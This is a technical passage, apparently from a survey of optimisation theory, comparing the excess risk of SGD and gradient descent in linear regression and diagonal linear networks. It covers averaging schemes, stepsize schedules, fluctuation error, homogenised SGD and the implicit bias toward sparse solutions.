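In the earlier example with the spectrum i^(-2), n = 10,000 and γ ≈ 0.101, the head has 31 directions. The fifth eigenvalue is 0.04, so each step shrinks the expected error in that direction by 0.4%, and after about 250 steps little more than a third is left. The final iterate's expected error is practically zero, but the average includes the early iterates and keeps 2.5% of the initial error, which adds 0.06% of the signal variance in that direction to the excess risk. Label noise brings m_5 to about 0.051σ² within a few hundred steps, which adds 0.0020σ² to the excess risk of each iterate. Successive iterates have similar errors, so averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise only as much as averaging 20 independent ones would, to about 0.0001σ², which is the σ²/n that each head direction adds to the excess risk.

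The hundredth eigenvalue is 10⁻⁴, and this direction takes on the order of 100,000 steps to learn. After 10,000 steps the expected error has fallen by only 10%, which is why the average misses 90% of the signal variance. The noise has also had little time to build up, so at the end m_100 is 0.0093σ², less than a fifth of its balance value, and it adds 9 × 10⁻⁷σ² to the risk of the last iterate. In the average, the noise adds 3 × 10⁻⁷σ², about 0.3% of what it adds in a head direction. The bound on this share is (γnλ)², or 1%, which is larger because it counts all the noise as if it had been present for the whole run.

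### Discarding the early iterates

Tail averaging discards the first s iterates of SGD and averages the remaining N = n − s. The first s steps multiply the expected error in direction i by (1 − γλ_i)^s, and so multiply that direction's contribution to the bias by (1 − γλ_i)^(2s). This factor is tiny for directions far inside the head and close to 1 for those far out in the tail.

The price is more variance. Zou and colleagues show that D/n becomes, up to constants,

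k*/N + γΣ_{k*<i≤k†} λ_i + nγ²Σ_{i>k†} λ_i²,

where k* now counts the eigenvalues of at least 1/(γN), and k† those of at least 1/(γn). Discarding the first half of the run in the i^(-2) example raises this factor from 0.0042 to 0.0068. In the example with 100 large eigenvalues, where full averaging misses 1.4% of the signal variance, tail averaging misses about 0.001%. Leaving out sampling noise, the variance rises from about 0.008σ² to 0.015σ². If the signal variance equals σ², the total excess risk falls from about 0.022σ² to 0.015σ². In the simulations of Zou and colleagues with d = 200, averaging the second half of the run also beat averaging all of it.

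Their upper and lower bounds for tail averaging did not match because the upper bound included a term for sampling noise from the head signal that did not shrink with s, and the lower bound had no such term. They conjectured that the upper bound could be improved. Zhao and colleagues showed that both bounds were loose. During the discarded steps, the large initial error in the head adds noise to every direction. The noise in the head decays before averaging begins, but the noise added to the tail stays.

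They give an example with noiseless labels, Gaussian inputs and two eigenvalues, 1 and 1/(4γN). The initial error has size 1 and lies entirely in the first direction, and s = N. For γ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the excess risk is at least 2 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the older lower bound is below 10⁻⁹⁰. With noisy labels, the surviving noise rarely matters because, up to constants, it is at most ‖w*‖²/(γNσ²) times the label noise in the tail, and this ratio falls as N grows.

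The new bounds match only if sampling noise does not feed back on itself too strongly. For power-law spectra, a single small stepsize ensures this for every run length, while the guarantee for arbitrary spectra needs a stepsize that shrinks as the run gets longer. Zhao and colleagues also show why the fourth-moment conditions alone cannot guarantee matching bounds. They compare two one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, one Gaussian and the other equal to 0 half the time and to ±√2 otherwise. Both satisfy the conditions with α = 3 and β = 1. Without label noise, each step with γ = 0.1 multiplies the expected squared error by 0.83 for the Gaussian input and by 0.82 for the other. After 1,000 discarded steps, the two risks differ by a factor of order 100,000, although both are by then negligible in practice.

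### Using the last iterate

Practitioners usually keep the last weights instead of averaging. With a constant stepsize and noisy labels, the risk of the last iterate does not go to zero, as *Accelerated SGD for Non-Strongly-Convex Least Squares* (2022) points out. Each direction whose variance has levelled off contributes about γλ_iσ²/2, so the total approaches γσ²·tr H/2 or somewhat more as n grows. In the i^(-2) example with Gaussian inputs, the recursion gives a risk of about 0.1σ² for the last iterate and about 0.0024σ² for the average of all iterates.

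Without label noise, this floor disappears. *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime* (2021) proved a log(n)/n rate for the last iterate, using a constant stepsize that depends on the planned number of steps. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) removed the logarithm for quadratic losses and allowed any constant stepsize below the stability limit.

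The usual remedy for label noise is to shrink the stepsize. In *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) keep it constant for s steps and then halve it every K steps, where K = (n − s)/log₂(n − s). Later steps shrink the noise from the early, large stepsizes, and the noise added late is small because the stepsize is small. In a head direction, the iterate keeps adjusting until γλ_iK falls to about 1. The noise then adds about γλ_iσ², or σ²/K, to the risk, and later halvings hardly change it. The last iterate therefore behaves roughly like an average over K iterates. For n = 10,000 and s = 5,000, K is 407, so this estimate of the noise is about 12 times what it would be without the logarithm.

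The running sum does not help here, because the risk of the last iterate depends on B_n itself. Wu, Zou and colleagues use the inequality (1 − x)^t·x ≤ 1/t to show that sampling noise from step i affects the risk at step t with a weight of at most order 1/(t − i). These weights add up to about log t, so the proof requires an initial stepsize below 1/(3α·tr H·log(s + K)). The rates are close to those for averaging. On the spectrum i^(-2) both rates are n^(-1/2), and on an exponentially decaying spectrum the last iterate's rate is log²n/n, compared with log n/n for averaging.

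The upper and lower variance bounds match up to constants, but the bias bounds differ by a logarithm and part of the head signal. A later refinement, which Wu and colleagues restate in their 2025 comparison of GD, ridge regression and SGD, allows initial stepsizes up to 1/(4·tr H). It gives matching upper and lower bounds as long as the signal variance is at most a constant multiple of σ². Its bias term is exactly the excess risk of gradient descent on the true risk with the same stepsize sequence.

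The 2021 paper also compares halving the stepsize with decreasing it as a power of t. If the two schedules have the same initial stepsize and similar total movement, and the signal is not too strong relative to the noise, halving is worse by at most a constant factor on every problem. In simulations of six problems with d = 256, halving did clearly better.

The table applies the four outputs to the i^(-2) example with γ ≈ 0.101 and n = 10,000. It leaves out sampling noise.

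| Output | Signal variance missed, λ = 0.04 | Risk from label noise, λ = 0.04 | Signal variance missed, λ = 10⁻⁴ | Risk from label noise, λ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all iterates | 0.06% | 0.0001σ² | 90% | 3 × 10⁻⁷σ² |
| Average of the last 5,000 | about 0 | 0.0002σ² | 86% | 6 × 10⁻⁷σ² |
| Last iterate, constant stepsize | about 0 | 0.0020σ² | 82% | 9 × 10⁻⁷σ² |
| Last iterate, halving after step 5,000 | about 0 | 0.0004σ² | 89% | 5 × 10⁻⁷σ² |

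The choice of output changes the noise in the head by a factor of up to 20, but SGD learns little of the tail direction whichever output is used. Learning more of it would take more steps or larger ones.

### Inputs that the condition excludes

The fourth-moment condition excludes one-hot inputs, which equal the i-th coordinate vector with probability p_i, because rare coordinates would need an arbitrarily large α. SGD still works well on these inputs because a step on the i-th coordinate vector changes only the i-th weight, so errors in one direction add no noise to the others. With label noise of variance σ², each step replaces m_i, the expected squared error of the i-th weight, with (1 − p_i(2γ − γ²))m_i + γ²σ²p_i. This recursion is stable for every step size γ below 2, however small the probabilities are. The variance half of the proof still works, with R² = 1 because every input has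 length 1. Only the bias half fails, because it allows for noise that spreads across directions.

Later work filled this gap with separate proofs. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) gives a risk bound for tail-averaged SGD on one-hot inputs. *Risk Bounds of Accelerated SGD for Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2023) does the same for SGD with momentum, and its label-noise term again combines k*/N with the sum of the squared tail eigenvalues. The noiseless last-iterate rate of log(n)/n from 2021 also covers one-hot inputs, since it requires only the weaker condition with A = I.

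*Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) derives a closed formula for the risk of the last iterate on power-law spectra. It covers a constant stepsize of 1 and a stepsize that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a run of known length. For one-hot inputs with a constant stepsize of 1, each weight equals the latest label for its coordinate, so the excess risk approaches σ² as n grows. A falling stepsize lets later labels adjust the weight without replacing it, so the final weight averages over many labels.

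## The view that sampling noise only adds error

One-pass SGD and the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ differ in both randomness and length of training, so comparing their risks cannot isolate the effect of sampling noise. A cleaner comparison runs GD and with-replacement SGD on the same training set, with the same starting point, stepsize and number of steps, so that only the random choice of examples differs. SGD's excess risk, averaged over that choice, is never below GD's. The proof takes a few lines and requires no assumption about the inputs, labels or covariance spectrum.

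### The average run follows gradient descent

Fix the training set, and let Ĥ = XᵀX/n be the sample version of the covariance H. Write g_t for the GD iterate, which satisfies

g_{t+1} = g_t − γ(Ĥg_t − XᵀY/n).

Averaged over the next draw, the update of with-replacement SGD is

E[w_{t+1} | w_t] = w_t − γ(Ĥw_t − XᵀY/n).

The right side is a matrix times w_t plus a constant, so averaging over the earlier draws replaces w_t with its mean. The mean therefore follows GD's recursion, and since both methods start at zero, E[w_t] = g_t at every step.

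Now write w_t = g_t + δ_t, where δ_t has mean zero, and expand the excess risk:

(w_t − w*)ᵀH(w_t − w*) = (g_t − w*)ᵀH(g_t − w*) + 2(g_t − w*)ᵀHδ_t + δ_tᵀHδ_t.

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

E[excess risk of w_t] = excess risk of g_t + E[δ_tᵀHδ_t].

The last term, the fluctuation error, cannot be negative because H has no negative eigenvalues. Zou and colleagues (2022) stated this decomposition for models that can interpolate and called the fluctuation error always positive. More exactly, it is zero at the start, positive once different sequences of draws lead to different predictions, and zero again in the limit. The decomposition also holds without interpolation, and *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) uses it for models that may have fewer weights than examples.

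The argument also holds for any stepsize schedule fixed in advance, which leaves the recursion linear, and for averaged iterates, since the average of SGD's iterates has the average of GD's iterates as its mean. It holds for mini-batches too, provided that SGD draws each batch afresh from the whole training set. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) uses a fluctuation process of this kind for batches whose size varies during training. The test error can be any convex loss, because the average loss of random weights is at least the loss of their mean (Jensen's inequality). For the same reason, as Paquette and colleagues point out, the conclusion still holds when the test data and training data have different distributions. The argument does not cover a classifier's error rate, which is not convex in the weights.

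GD is at least as good as SGD at every stepsize and number of steps, so the best-tuned GD is also at least as good as the best-tuned SGD. This comparison does not account for compute, since each GD step uses n gradients and each SGD step uses only one.

The argument concerns the average risk over runs, so a single run of SGD can still have a lower risk than GD. Someone who monitors a validation set and keeps the best weights along a noisy path could even benefit from the noise. In high dimension this possibility largely disappears, because all runs have nearly the same risk.

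### What the fluctuation error depends on

The size of the fluctuation error depends on how well the weights currently fit the training set. To show this, Zou and colleagues track the error relative to ŵ instead of w*. One SGD step multiplies w_t − ŵ by I − γx_jx_jᵀ and adds nothing, because ŵ fits every label exactly. Let E_t be the average of (w_t − ŵ)(w_t − ŵ)ᵀ over the draws. Then

E_{t+1} = (I − γĤ)E_t(I − γĤ) + γ²N(E_t),

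N(E) = (1/n)Σ_j x_jx_jᵀEx_jx_jᵀ − ĤEĤ.

This is the one-pass recursion with Ĥ in place of H and ŵ in place of w*, but without the term for label noise. The label noise is already in ŵ. Repeating the recursion t times and subtracting GD's part gives an exact formula:

fluctuation error = γ² Σ_{k<t} tr[H(I − γĤ)^(t−1−k) N(E_k) (I − γĤ)^(t−1−k)].

Step k adds the noise N(E_k), and the later steps shrink it.

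To bound the sum, Zou and colleagues drop −ĤEĤ and look at the number x_jᵀ(I − γĤ)^s H(I − γĤ)^s x_j. It measures how strongly noise that entered through example j still affects new predictions s steps later. If U_s is an upper bound on this number for all n examples, then

fluctuation error ≤ γ² Σ_{k<t} U_{t−1−k} · (mean squared training error at step k).

Sampling noise is proportional to the training error, and it fades at a rate that depends on U_s. Splitting H into Ĥ and H − Ĥ gives a bound on U_s with two parts. Later training steps shrink exactly the directions that Ĥ weights, so the first part falls like tr H·log n/(γ(s + 1)). The second part, which reflects the mismatch between the sample and the population, is smaller by a factor of about √n. It need not fade with s, though, because training on Ĥ barely moves some directions that H weights.

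The resulting theorem holds with high probability over the inputs, for light-tailed inputs with independent coordinates after rescaling and for stepsizes up to a constant divided by tr H. For any index k, and up to constants,

fluctuation error ≤ M_t · { (log t/t)·[tr H·log n + k·(log n)^(5/2)/√n] + γ·((log n)^(5/2)/√n)·Σ_{i>k} λ_i }.

Here M_t is the smaller of ‖ŵ‖² and γt times the mean squared training label.

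At a fixed stepsize, the whole bound goes to zero as t grows. M_t never exceeds ‖ŵ‖², which is fixed for a given training set. With k ≈ √t, the first part of the bracket shrinks like log t/√t, and the second part shrinks because the eigenvalues have a finite sum. This happens because sampling noise dies out near an interpolator, which is also why SGD converges at a constant stepsize. Earlier bounds for with-replacement SGD grew without limit as t increased, even though SGD converges to ŵ.

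Before that limit, the bound is much less favourable. Early in training, M_t is γt times the mean squared label, and the bound becomes γ·tr H times the mean squared label, up to logarithms, which does not improve as n grows. This is about right for the last iterate at a constant stepsize. While the training error is near σ², that iterate has about the same noise level as the last iterate of one-pass SGD, γσ²·tr H/2.

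Shrinking the stepsize removes most of this error. Lin and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs with spectrum i^(-a), σ² = 1, and a stepsize that starts at γ and halves at regular intervals. Let T be γ times the number of steps, divided by the logarithm of that number. When T is at most of order n and γ is at most of order 1/log n, the fluctuation error lies, up to constants, between γ·T^(1/a−1) and log n times that. For the spectrum i^(-2) and T = n, these bounds are γ/√n and γ·log n/√n, while label noise adds about 1/√n to GD's risk. Sampling noise therefore raises the risk by at most a constant factor. Their lower bound was the first to show that some fluctuation error is unavoidable on these spectra.

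Zou and colleagues also compared the two methods in simulations with d = 256, n = 128 and σ² = 1, drawing w* from a standard normal distribution. They used the spectra i^(-1)log^(-2)(i + 10) and i^(-2), ran each method with stepsizes 0.2 and 0.02, and averaged SGD's risk over 100 runs on the same data. GD had the lower excess risk. This follows from the algebra, so the simulations mainly show that the gap is large enough to see. The gap is roughly γ·tr H/2 times the recent training error. At stepsize 0.2, this is about 16% of the training error for i^(-2), where tr H is 1.64, and about 6% for the slower spectrum, where tr H is 0.65. At stepsize 0.02, both figures are ten times smaller.

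### Replacing the random draws with continuous noise

A second line of work describes the whole course of training instead of bounding it. It replaces SGD's random draws with Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent Gaussian increments. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) adds noise to gradient flow with the same covariance as SGD's mini-batch gradients. When discretised with SGD's stepsize, this process has the same mean and covariance as SGD at every step.

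The noise covariance has to depend on the weights, as a small example from Ali and colleagues shows. Suppose there is one weight and all labels are zero. Each SGD step multiplies the weight by a factor with absolute value below 1, so the weight and the noise both go to zero. A diffusion whose noise is proportional to the weight behaves the same way. Several earlier papers had used a constant noise covariance for convenience, which makes the weight fluctuate around zero forever. Constant noise therefore gives the model a permanent error that SGD itself doesn't have when it can interpolate.

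The regularisation that Ali and colleagues find comes from stopping gradient flow early, not from the noise. For a fixed training matrix, stochastic gradient flow has exactly the bias of gradient flow, and mini-batching adds only variance. Gradient flow stopped at time t has at most the bias of ridge regression with penalty 1/t and at most 1.69 times its variance. The variance added by mini-batching is linear in the stepsize divided by the batch size. Part of it persists as t grows, but that part is zero when there are at least as many weights as examples.

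In their main numerical example, with 100 examples, 500 correlated features and batches of 20, SGD's risk was at most 1.72 times that of ridge regression along the whole path. When they chose the stopping time for stochastic gradient flow and the ridge penalty to balance bias and variance, the ratio was 1.0032. But the stepsize was only 0.000225, which made the noise tiny and SGD nearly the same as GD. The example shows that such small noise adds little risk, and it gives no evidence that the noise helps.

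### Homogenised SGD

Ali and colleagues left open whether their process stays close to SGD in a precise sense. Paquette and colleagues proved such a result for a similar diffusion, called homogenised SGD, in which the approximation improves as the dimension grows and the stepsize need not be small. With s counting SGD steps, it reads

dW = −γĤ(W − ŵ)ds + γ·√(L(W)Ĥ) dB,

where L(W) is the mean squared training error and B is Brownian motion in d dimensions. (If no interpolator exists, ŵ stands for the least-squares solution.) The first term is gradient flow. The second replaces the exact covariance of a one-example gradient, which is the average of e_j²x_jx_jᵀ minus a small correction, with the average of e_j² times the average of x_jx_jᵀ. This treats the size of an example's error e_j as unrelated to its input.

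The noise in every direction then depends on the weights only through one number, the training error. Let G_s be the gradient-flow path with the same stepsize, and R the excess risk. In high dimension the training error L_s and the excess risk R_s follow

L_s = L(G_s) + γ² ∫₀ˢ tr(Ĥ² e^(−2γĤ(s−u))) L_u du,

R_s = R(G_s) + γ² ∫₀ˢ tr(HĤ e^(−2γĤ(s−u))) L_u du.

The first line is a Volterra equation, an integral equation in which the unknown function appears on both sides. Noise at time u is proportional to the training error at that time. It then decays, but what remains raises the later training error, which produces more noise. In the second line, the same noise adds to the excess risk. Both integrals are non-negative, so Paquette and colleagues found no regularising effect of the noise. At every moment, the risk of SGD is the risk of gradient flow plus a penalty, and SGD overfits whenever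 gradient flow does.

The equivalence theorem covers as many steps as any fixed number of passes over the data, when n and d are polynomially related. Over that span, the probability that SGD and homogenised SGD ever differ by more than a small power of 1/d, in training loss or in population risk, falls faster than any power of 1/d. The two risk curves also vary little from run to run in high dimension. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, a companion paper by Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), tests this on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, passed through 2,000 random features. The integral equations matched a single run of SGD at several stepsizes.

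These exact formulas require that no small group of examples dominates the training matrix and that the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is a vanishing fraction of the sum of all the eigenvalues. The spectrum i^(-2) fails the second condition, since its first eigenvalue is about 61% of the sum. The mean-path argument still applies to that spectrum, but the integral equations can serve only as an approximate guide.

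### The long-run penalty

If the stepsize stays constant and below 2/tr Ĥ, the integral equations have a simple limit:

L_∞ = L(ŵ)/(1 − γ·tr Ĥ/2),

R_∞ − R(ŵ) = (γ/2)·tr(HP)·L_∞,

where P projects onto the span of the training inputs. The penalty is proportional to the stepsize times the final training error. When ŵ interpolates, L(ŵ) is zero, so the final training error and the penalty are zero as well.

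Without interpolation, the penalty can be large. With 10,000 examples and 100 features of equal variance, the least-squares solution has training error 0.99σ² and excess risk of about 0.01σ². SGD with stepsize γ = 1/(6·tr H) has a final training error of about 1.08σ² and a penalty of 1/12 of that, or 0.09σ², which is nine times the excess risk of least squares. Paquette and colleagues describe the penalty as often orders of magnitude smaller than other errors, which is true when the final training error or the stepsize is small. Letting the stepsize fall to zero slowly enough removes the penalty in every case. Adding a ridge term to an overparameterised problem brings the penalty back, because the weights then no longer fit the labels exactly.

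Even a penalty that eventually vanishes may take many steps to do so. The earlier example with 100 eigenvalues of 1/100 and 10⁸ tiny ones meets the condition on the largest eigenvalue. With n = 10,000, γ = 1/12 and all the signal in the 100 large directions, the integral equations give the following values for the last iterate.

| Steps | Training error of SGD | Excess risk of GD | Fluctuation error |
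|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.88σ² | 0.010σ² | 0.037σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.21σ² | 0.010σ² | 0.009σ² |
| 500,000 | 0.0004σ² | 0.010σ² | 0.00002σ² |

GD's risk hardly changes between 10,000 and 500,000 steps, because it learns the large directions within the first few thousand steps and then fits the label noise harmlessly with the tail. Sampling noise makes up most of SGD's risk after 10,000 steps, still nearly doubles the risk after 100,000, and is negligible after 500,000. Benign overfitting helps SGD here because fitting the label noise also removes the sampling noise.

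### Two kinds of SGD, two kinds of descent

The abstract of the 2022 paper by Zou and colleagues suggests that SGD "always performs worse" than GD. Their theorem concerns with-replacement SGD, whose average step descends the training risk. The average step of one-pass SGD descends the population risk instead, so the mean-path argument gives it a different partner. Its mean u_t satisfies

u_{t+1} = u_t − γH(u_t − w*),

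which is GD on the population risk. Repeating the expansion gives

E[excess risk of one-pass SGD] = excess risk of u_t + a non-negative term.

Sampling noise only adds error here too, but the comparison is with GD on the population risk, which nobody can run because it requires H and w*. That method has no error from label noise, so every method that learns from noisy examples is at a disadvantage against it.

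GD on the training set does not follow this path, even on average over training sets. After two steps its weights depend on Ĥ², and for Gaussian inputs the average of Ĥ² is H² + (H² + tr(H)·H)/n. The extra term arises because GD uses the same examples in both steps, which one-pass SGD does not. So neither the theorem of Zou and colleagues nor the argument for u_t shows whether one pass of SGD does better than GD on the same n examples. Wu and colleagues construct problems on which one pass beats GD at every stopping time, and these do not contradict the 2022 theorem.

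With-replacement SGD is one-pass SGD on an artificial population that consists of the n training examples, each with probability 1/n. Paquette and colleagues use this to relate it to one-pass SGD on the true population. If n grows while the number of steps stays fixed, the training set approximates the population well, and the two versions of homogenised SGD converge to each other. They diverge once the number of steps is comparable to n. After n steps, with-replacement SGD has used only about 63% of the examples, some of them several times, while one-pass SGD has used each once.

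The noise also dies out in with-replacement SGD but persists in one-pass SGD with noisy labels. However, overfitting late in training can happen only on a fixed dataset. In simulations with 2,000 features, Paquette and colleagues found that the population risk of with-replacement SGD fell and then rose again, which did not happen with fresh data.

Multi-epoch SGD, the version closest to practice, fits neither description. Its steps within an epoch are not GD steps on average, and its mean iterate departs from GD's path. Zou and colleagues left open whether shuffling the data gives better predictions than sampling with replacement.

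The argument also relies on the update being linear in the weights. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, derive the exact high-dimensional behaviour of SGD for a broad class of models as n and d grow in proportion. For least squares, they recover the agreement between SGD and its diffusion approximation at large stepsizes. For other models, SGD differs from both the diffusion and gradient flow, and in their simulations it could reach local minima of the training loss that give different predictions. The diffusion approach can still extend to some models beyond linear regression. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves a counterpart of homogenised SGD for a model whose predictions are linear in the input but not in the trained weights.

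## The view that noise selects a different solution

In plain linear regression, GD and with-replacement SGD converge to the same interpolator ŵ, so sampling noise cannot change the final predictor. It can change the path to ŵ, which matters if training stops early. In models that are linear in the input but not in the trained parameters, noise can also change the solution that training converges to. The theorems in which noise selects a better solution concern these two cases.

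### Two routes to the same solution

In *Direction Matters*, Wu and colleagues start with two training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with label zero. The solution is w = 0, and XXᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 1. One GD step multiplies the first weight by 1 − 2γ and the second by 1 − γ/2. One epoch of SGD takes a full step on each input, which multiplies the weights by 1 − 4γ and 1 − γ.

At γ = 0.55 the GD factors are −0.1 and 0.725, so GD converges and learns the large-eigenvalue direction before the small-eigenvalue one. The SGD factors are −1.2 and 0.45. SGD learns the small-eigenvalue direction quickly but overshoots along the large-eigenvalue direction by more each time, so it can learn that direction only after the stepsize drops. The table shows both methods starting from (0.6, 0.6), with 10 GD steps or SGD epochs at γ = 0.55 and then 20 at γ = 0.05.

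| Method | Weights after 10 | Weights after 30 | Squared distance to the solution | Mean squared training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3.7, 0.0002) | (0.043, 0.00007) | 0.0018 | 0.0037 |
| GD | (0, 0.024) | (0, 0.015) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

SGD's remaining error lies along the large-eigenvalue direction and GD's along the small one. Training error weights the squared error in each direction by its eigenvalue, so at equal training error, SGD is closer to the solution. After eight more epochs, SGD's training error matches GD's 0.0001, and its squared distance to the solution is a quarter of GD's. If new inputs vary equally in both directions, its excess risk is also a quarter of GD's.

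This advantage depends on stopping both methods at the same nonzero training error. After equal numbers of epochs, GD is closer to the solution in the table, and with unlimited training both methods reach it. The example also doesn't need randomness, because the two inputs are orthogonal and their order doesn't matter. GD with twice the stepsize gives exactly the same weights as SGD after every epoch. To match SGD on n examples, GD would need a stepsize about n times as large, which Wu and colleagues consider too large for practice.

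Their general theorem concerns multi-epoch SGD with noiseless labels. The inputs have uniformly random directions, in a dimension much larger than n, and random lengths of at most 1. H is then a multiple of the identity, and the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are close to the squared lengths of the inputs. For batches of one, the initial stepsize must be just above 2/‖x‖² for the longest input, so that steps on that input diverge, and below 2/‖x‖² for the second longest. A version with several diverging inputs allows larger stepsizes. At equal training error, SGD's excess risk above that of ŵ is close to the minimum possible, while GD's is larger by a factor of about the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

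The theorem compares only errors within the span of the training inputs. In the simulation of Wu and colleagues, 100 inputs span 1% of 10,000 dimensions, so even ŵ misses about 99% of the signal variance. The choice of direction therefore affects a small part of the total risk. At ordinary stepsizes, Chen and Nakatsukasa (2024), in *Eigen-componentwise convergence of SGD on quadratic programming*, found the usual order, in which SGD first reduces the error fastest along directions with large eigenvalues, though it later slows down there. *Complex Stochastic Gradient Descent and Directional Bias in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2026) extends the analysis of small stepsizes to kernel regression with complex-valued data.

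### A model that is not linear in its parameters

A diagonal linear network also predicts ⟨w, x⟩, but training adjusts two numbers behind each weight:

w_i = p_i² − q_i².

Some papers use a product of two parameters instead, which gives an equivalent model. Every p_i and q_i starts at α, the initialisation scale, so w starts at zero. The network can represent the same predictors as plain linear regression, and only the training differs.

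Take a quarter of the squared error as the loss, and let e = ⟨w, x⟩ − y be the prediction error on the drawn example. One SGD step replaces

p_i with p_i(1 − γex_i), and q_i with q_i(1 + γex_i).

To first order in γ, this changes w_i by −2γ(p_i² + q_i²)ex_i, whereas plain SGD changes it by −γex_i. The extra factor differs between coordinates and varies during training, so w does not remain a combination of the training inputs, and the argument for a shared limit fails. The mean-path argument also fails, because the update is no longer linear in the parameters.

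Gradient flow keeps a related structure. It gives p_i = α·exp(c_i) and q_i = α·exp(−c_i), where c is a combination of the training inputs, and hence

w_i = 2α²·sinh(2c_i).

If α is large, a small c is enough to fit the labels. The sinh function is almost linear near zero, so w is almost a combination of the training inputs, and the limit is close to ŵ. If α is small, c must be large. Since sinh grows exponentially, the coordinates with the largest |c_i| then dominate, and the limit approaches the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which has few nonzero weights. For any α, gradient flow converges to the interpolator that minimises

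Σ_i [w_i·arcsinh(w_i/(2α²)) − √(w_i² + 4α⁴)].

### Noise as a smaller initialisation

Under gradient flow, the product p_iq_i always equals α². Multiplying the two updates above shows that a finite SGD step multiplies this product by 1 − γ²e²x_i², which is slightly below 1 when the step is small. The product shrinks as long as SGD makes errors on the training examples, so the run ends up as if it had started from a smaller α.

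Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this for a diffusion with approximately SGD's noise covariance. With high probability, the diffusion converges to the interpolator that minimises the function above, with α replaced in coordinate i by the effective initialisation

α_∞,i = α·exp(−(γ/2)·Ĥ_ii·∫₀^∞ L_s ds).

Here Ĥ_ii is the mean square of the i-th input coordinate over the training set, L_s is the mean squared training error, and s is γ times the number of steps. The formula agrees with the step-by-step calculation if e² has mean L_s and is unrelated to x_i². Surprisingly, it also implies that slower training gives a stronger push towards sparsity.

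In their main experiment, Pesme and colleagues used 40 examples with 100 independent standard normal inputs each, five nonzero true weights and noiseless labels. They ran GD and SGD with the same stepsize, the largest that allowed convergence. SGD found a better predictor than GD at every initialisation scale they plotted, and the validation losses differed by more than a factor of ten. In a further test at α = 0.01, they computed α_∞ from an SGD run and then started GD at that smaller scale. GD converged to almost the same predictor as SGD, which is good evidence that the formula identifies the mechanism.

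The test also shows that GD can get the same benefit from a smaller initialisation. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that noiseless gradient flow minimises a modified ℓ1 norm as the initialisation goes to zero. A smaller initialisation slows training, however, because p = q = 0 is a stationary point of the loss and a run that starts near it takes a long time to leave. SGD's advantage is therefore proven only over GD with the same α, not over GD with the best α.

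The size of the effect depends heavily on the stepsize. If the five true weights in the experiment equal 1, α = 0.01, and the training error falls as it does under gradient flow, then the formula reduces α to about 0.006 at γ = 0.05. But the theorem guarantees convergence only for stepsizes up to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in this setting, and at that stepsize α shrinks by about 0.003%. The evidence for a large effect therefore comes from the experiments and from later work on finite steps.

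This selection also requires a fixed training set. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* treats one-pass SGD with noiseless labels. Its limiting diffusion reaches zero risk exponentially fast for any constant stepsize below a threshold, so with unlimited fresh data there are no good and bad interpolators for the noise to select between.

### Large stepsizes help SGD and can hurt GD

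*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) analyses the actual updates instead of the diffusion, for any batch size and any stepsizes for which the run converges. GD takes finite steps too, so each step also shrinks p_iq_i, by the factor 1 − γ²g_i², where g_i is the average of ex_i over the training set. For both GD and SGD, the total shrinkage in coordinate i is exp(−Gain_i), where Gain_i is roughly the sum of the squared gradient steps in that coordinate. When α is small, the limit approximately minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm that penalises |w_i| more when Gain_i is larger.

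A large gain helps if it is about equal in all coordinates, since the penalty is then close to the ordinary ℓ1 norm. SGD meets this condition much better than GD, even at the first step. Consider 50 examples with 100 standard normal inputs, where four true weights equal 1 and the rest are 0. At w = 0, the expected square of the one-example gradient is 6 in the four relevant coordinates and 4 in the others, while for the full-batch gradient it is 1.1 and 0.08. GD therefore penalises the relevant coordinates about 14 times as strongly as the others, compared with 1.5 times for SGD.

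In noiseless tests with 20 examples, 30 inputs and three nonzero weights, Even and colleagues found that larger stepsizes improved SGD's test loss and worsened GD's. The gap was widest just below the stepsize at which training diverges. At such stepsizes, the loss curves too sharply around the sparse solution for GD to settle there. GD instead oscillates along the relevant coordinates and drifts to a flatter solution that puts less weight on them. The formula for the limit is a theorem, but the evidence that the first few steps largely determine the gain comes from these runs.

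*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) has since narrowed the conclusion about GD. A finite step changes the ratio p_i/q_i as well as the product. With z = γg_i, the logarithm of the ratio changes by −2z − (2/3)z³ − ..., and only the first term belongs to the structure that gradient flow preserves. Sanyal et al. call the accumulated remainder the drift, which Even et al. had treated as negligible at moderate stepsizes. The drift builds up while the gradient keeps its sign and largely cancels once GD oscillates, whereas the gain grows in both phases.

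Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two training examples and three weights. A sparse solution (0, 0, 3.1) and a denser solution (2.19, 2.19, 0) both fit the labels. At γ = 0.3 the drift offsets much of the gain, and GD ends nearer the sparse solution. At γ = 0.4 GD oscillates and puts more weight on the first two coordinates. A large stepsize therefore does not always hurt GD.

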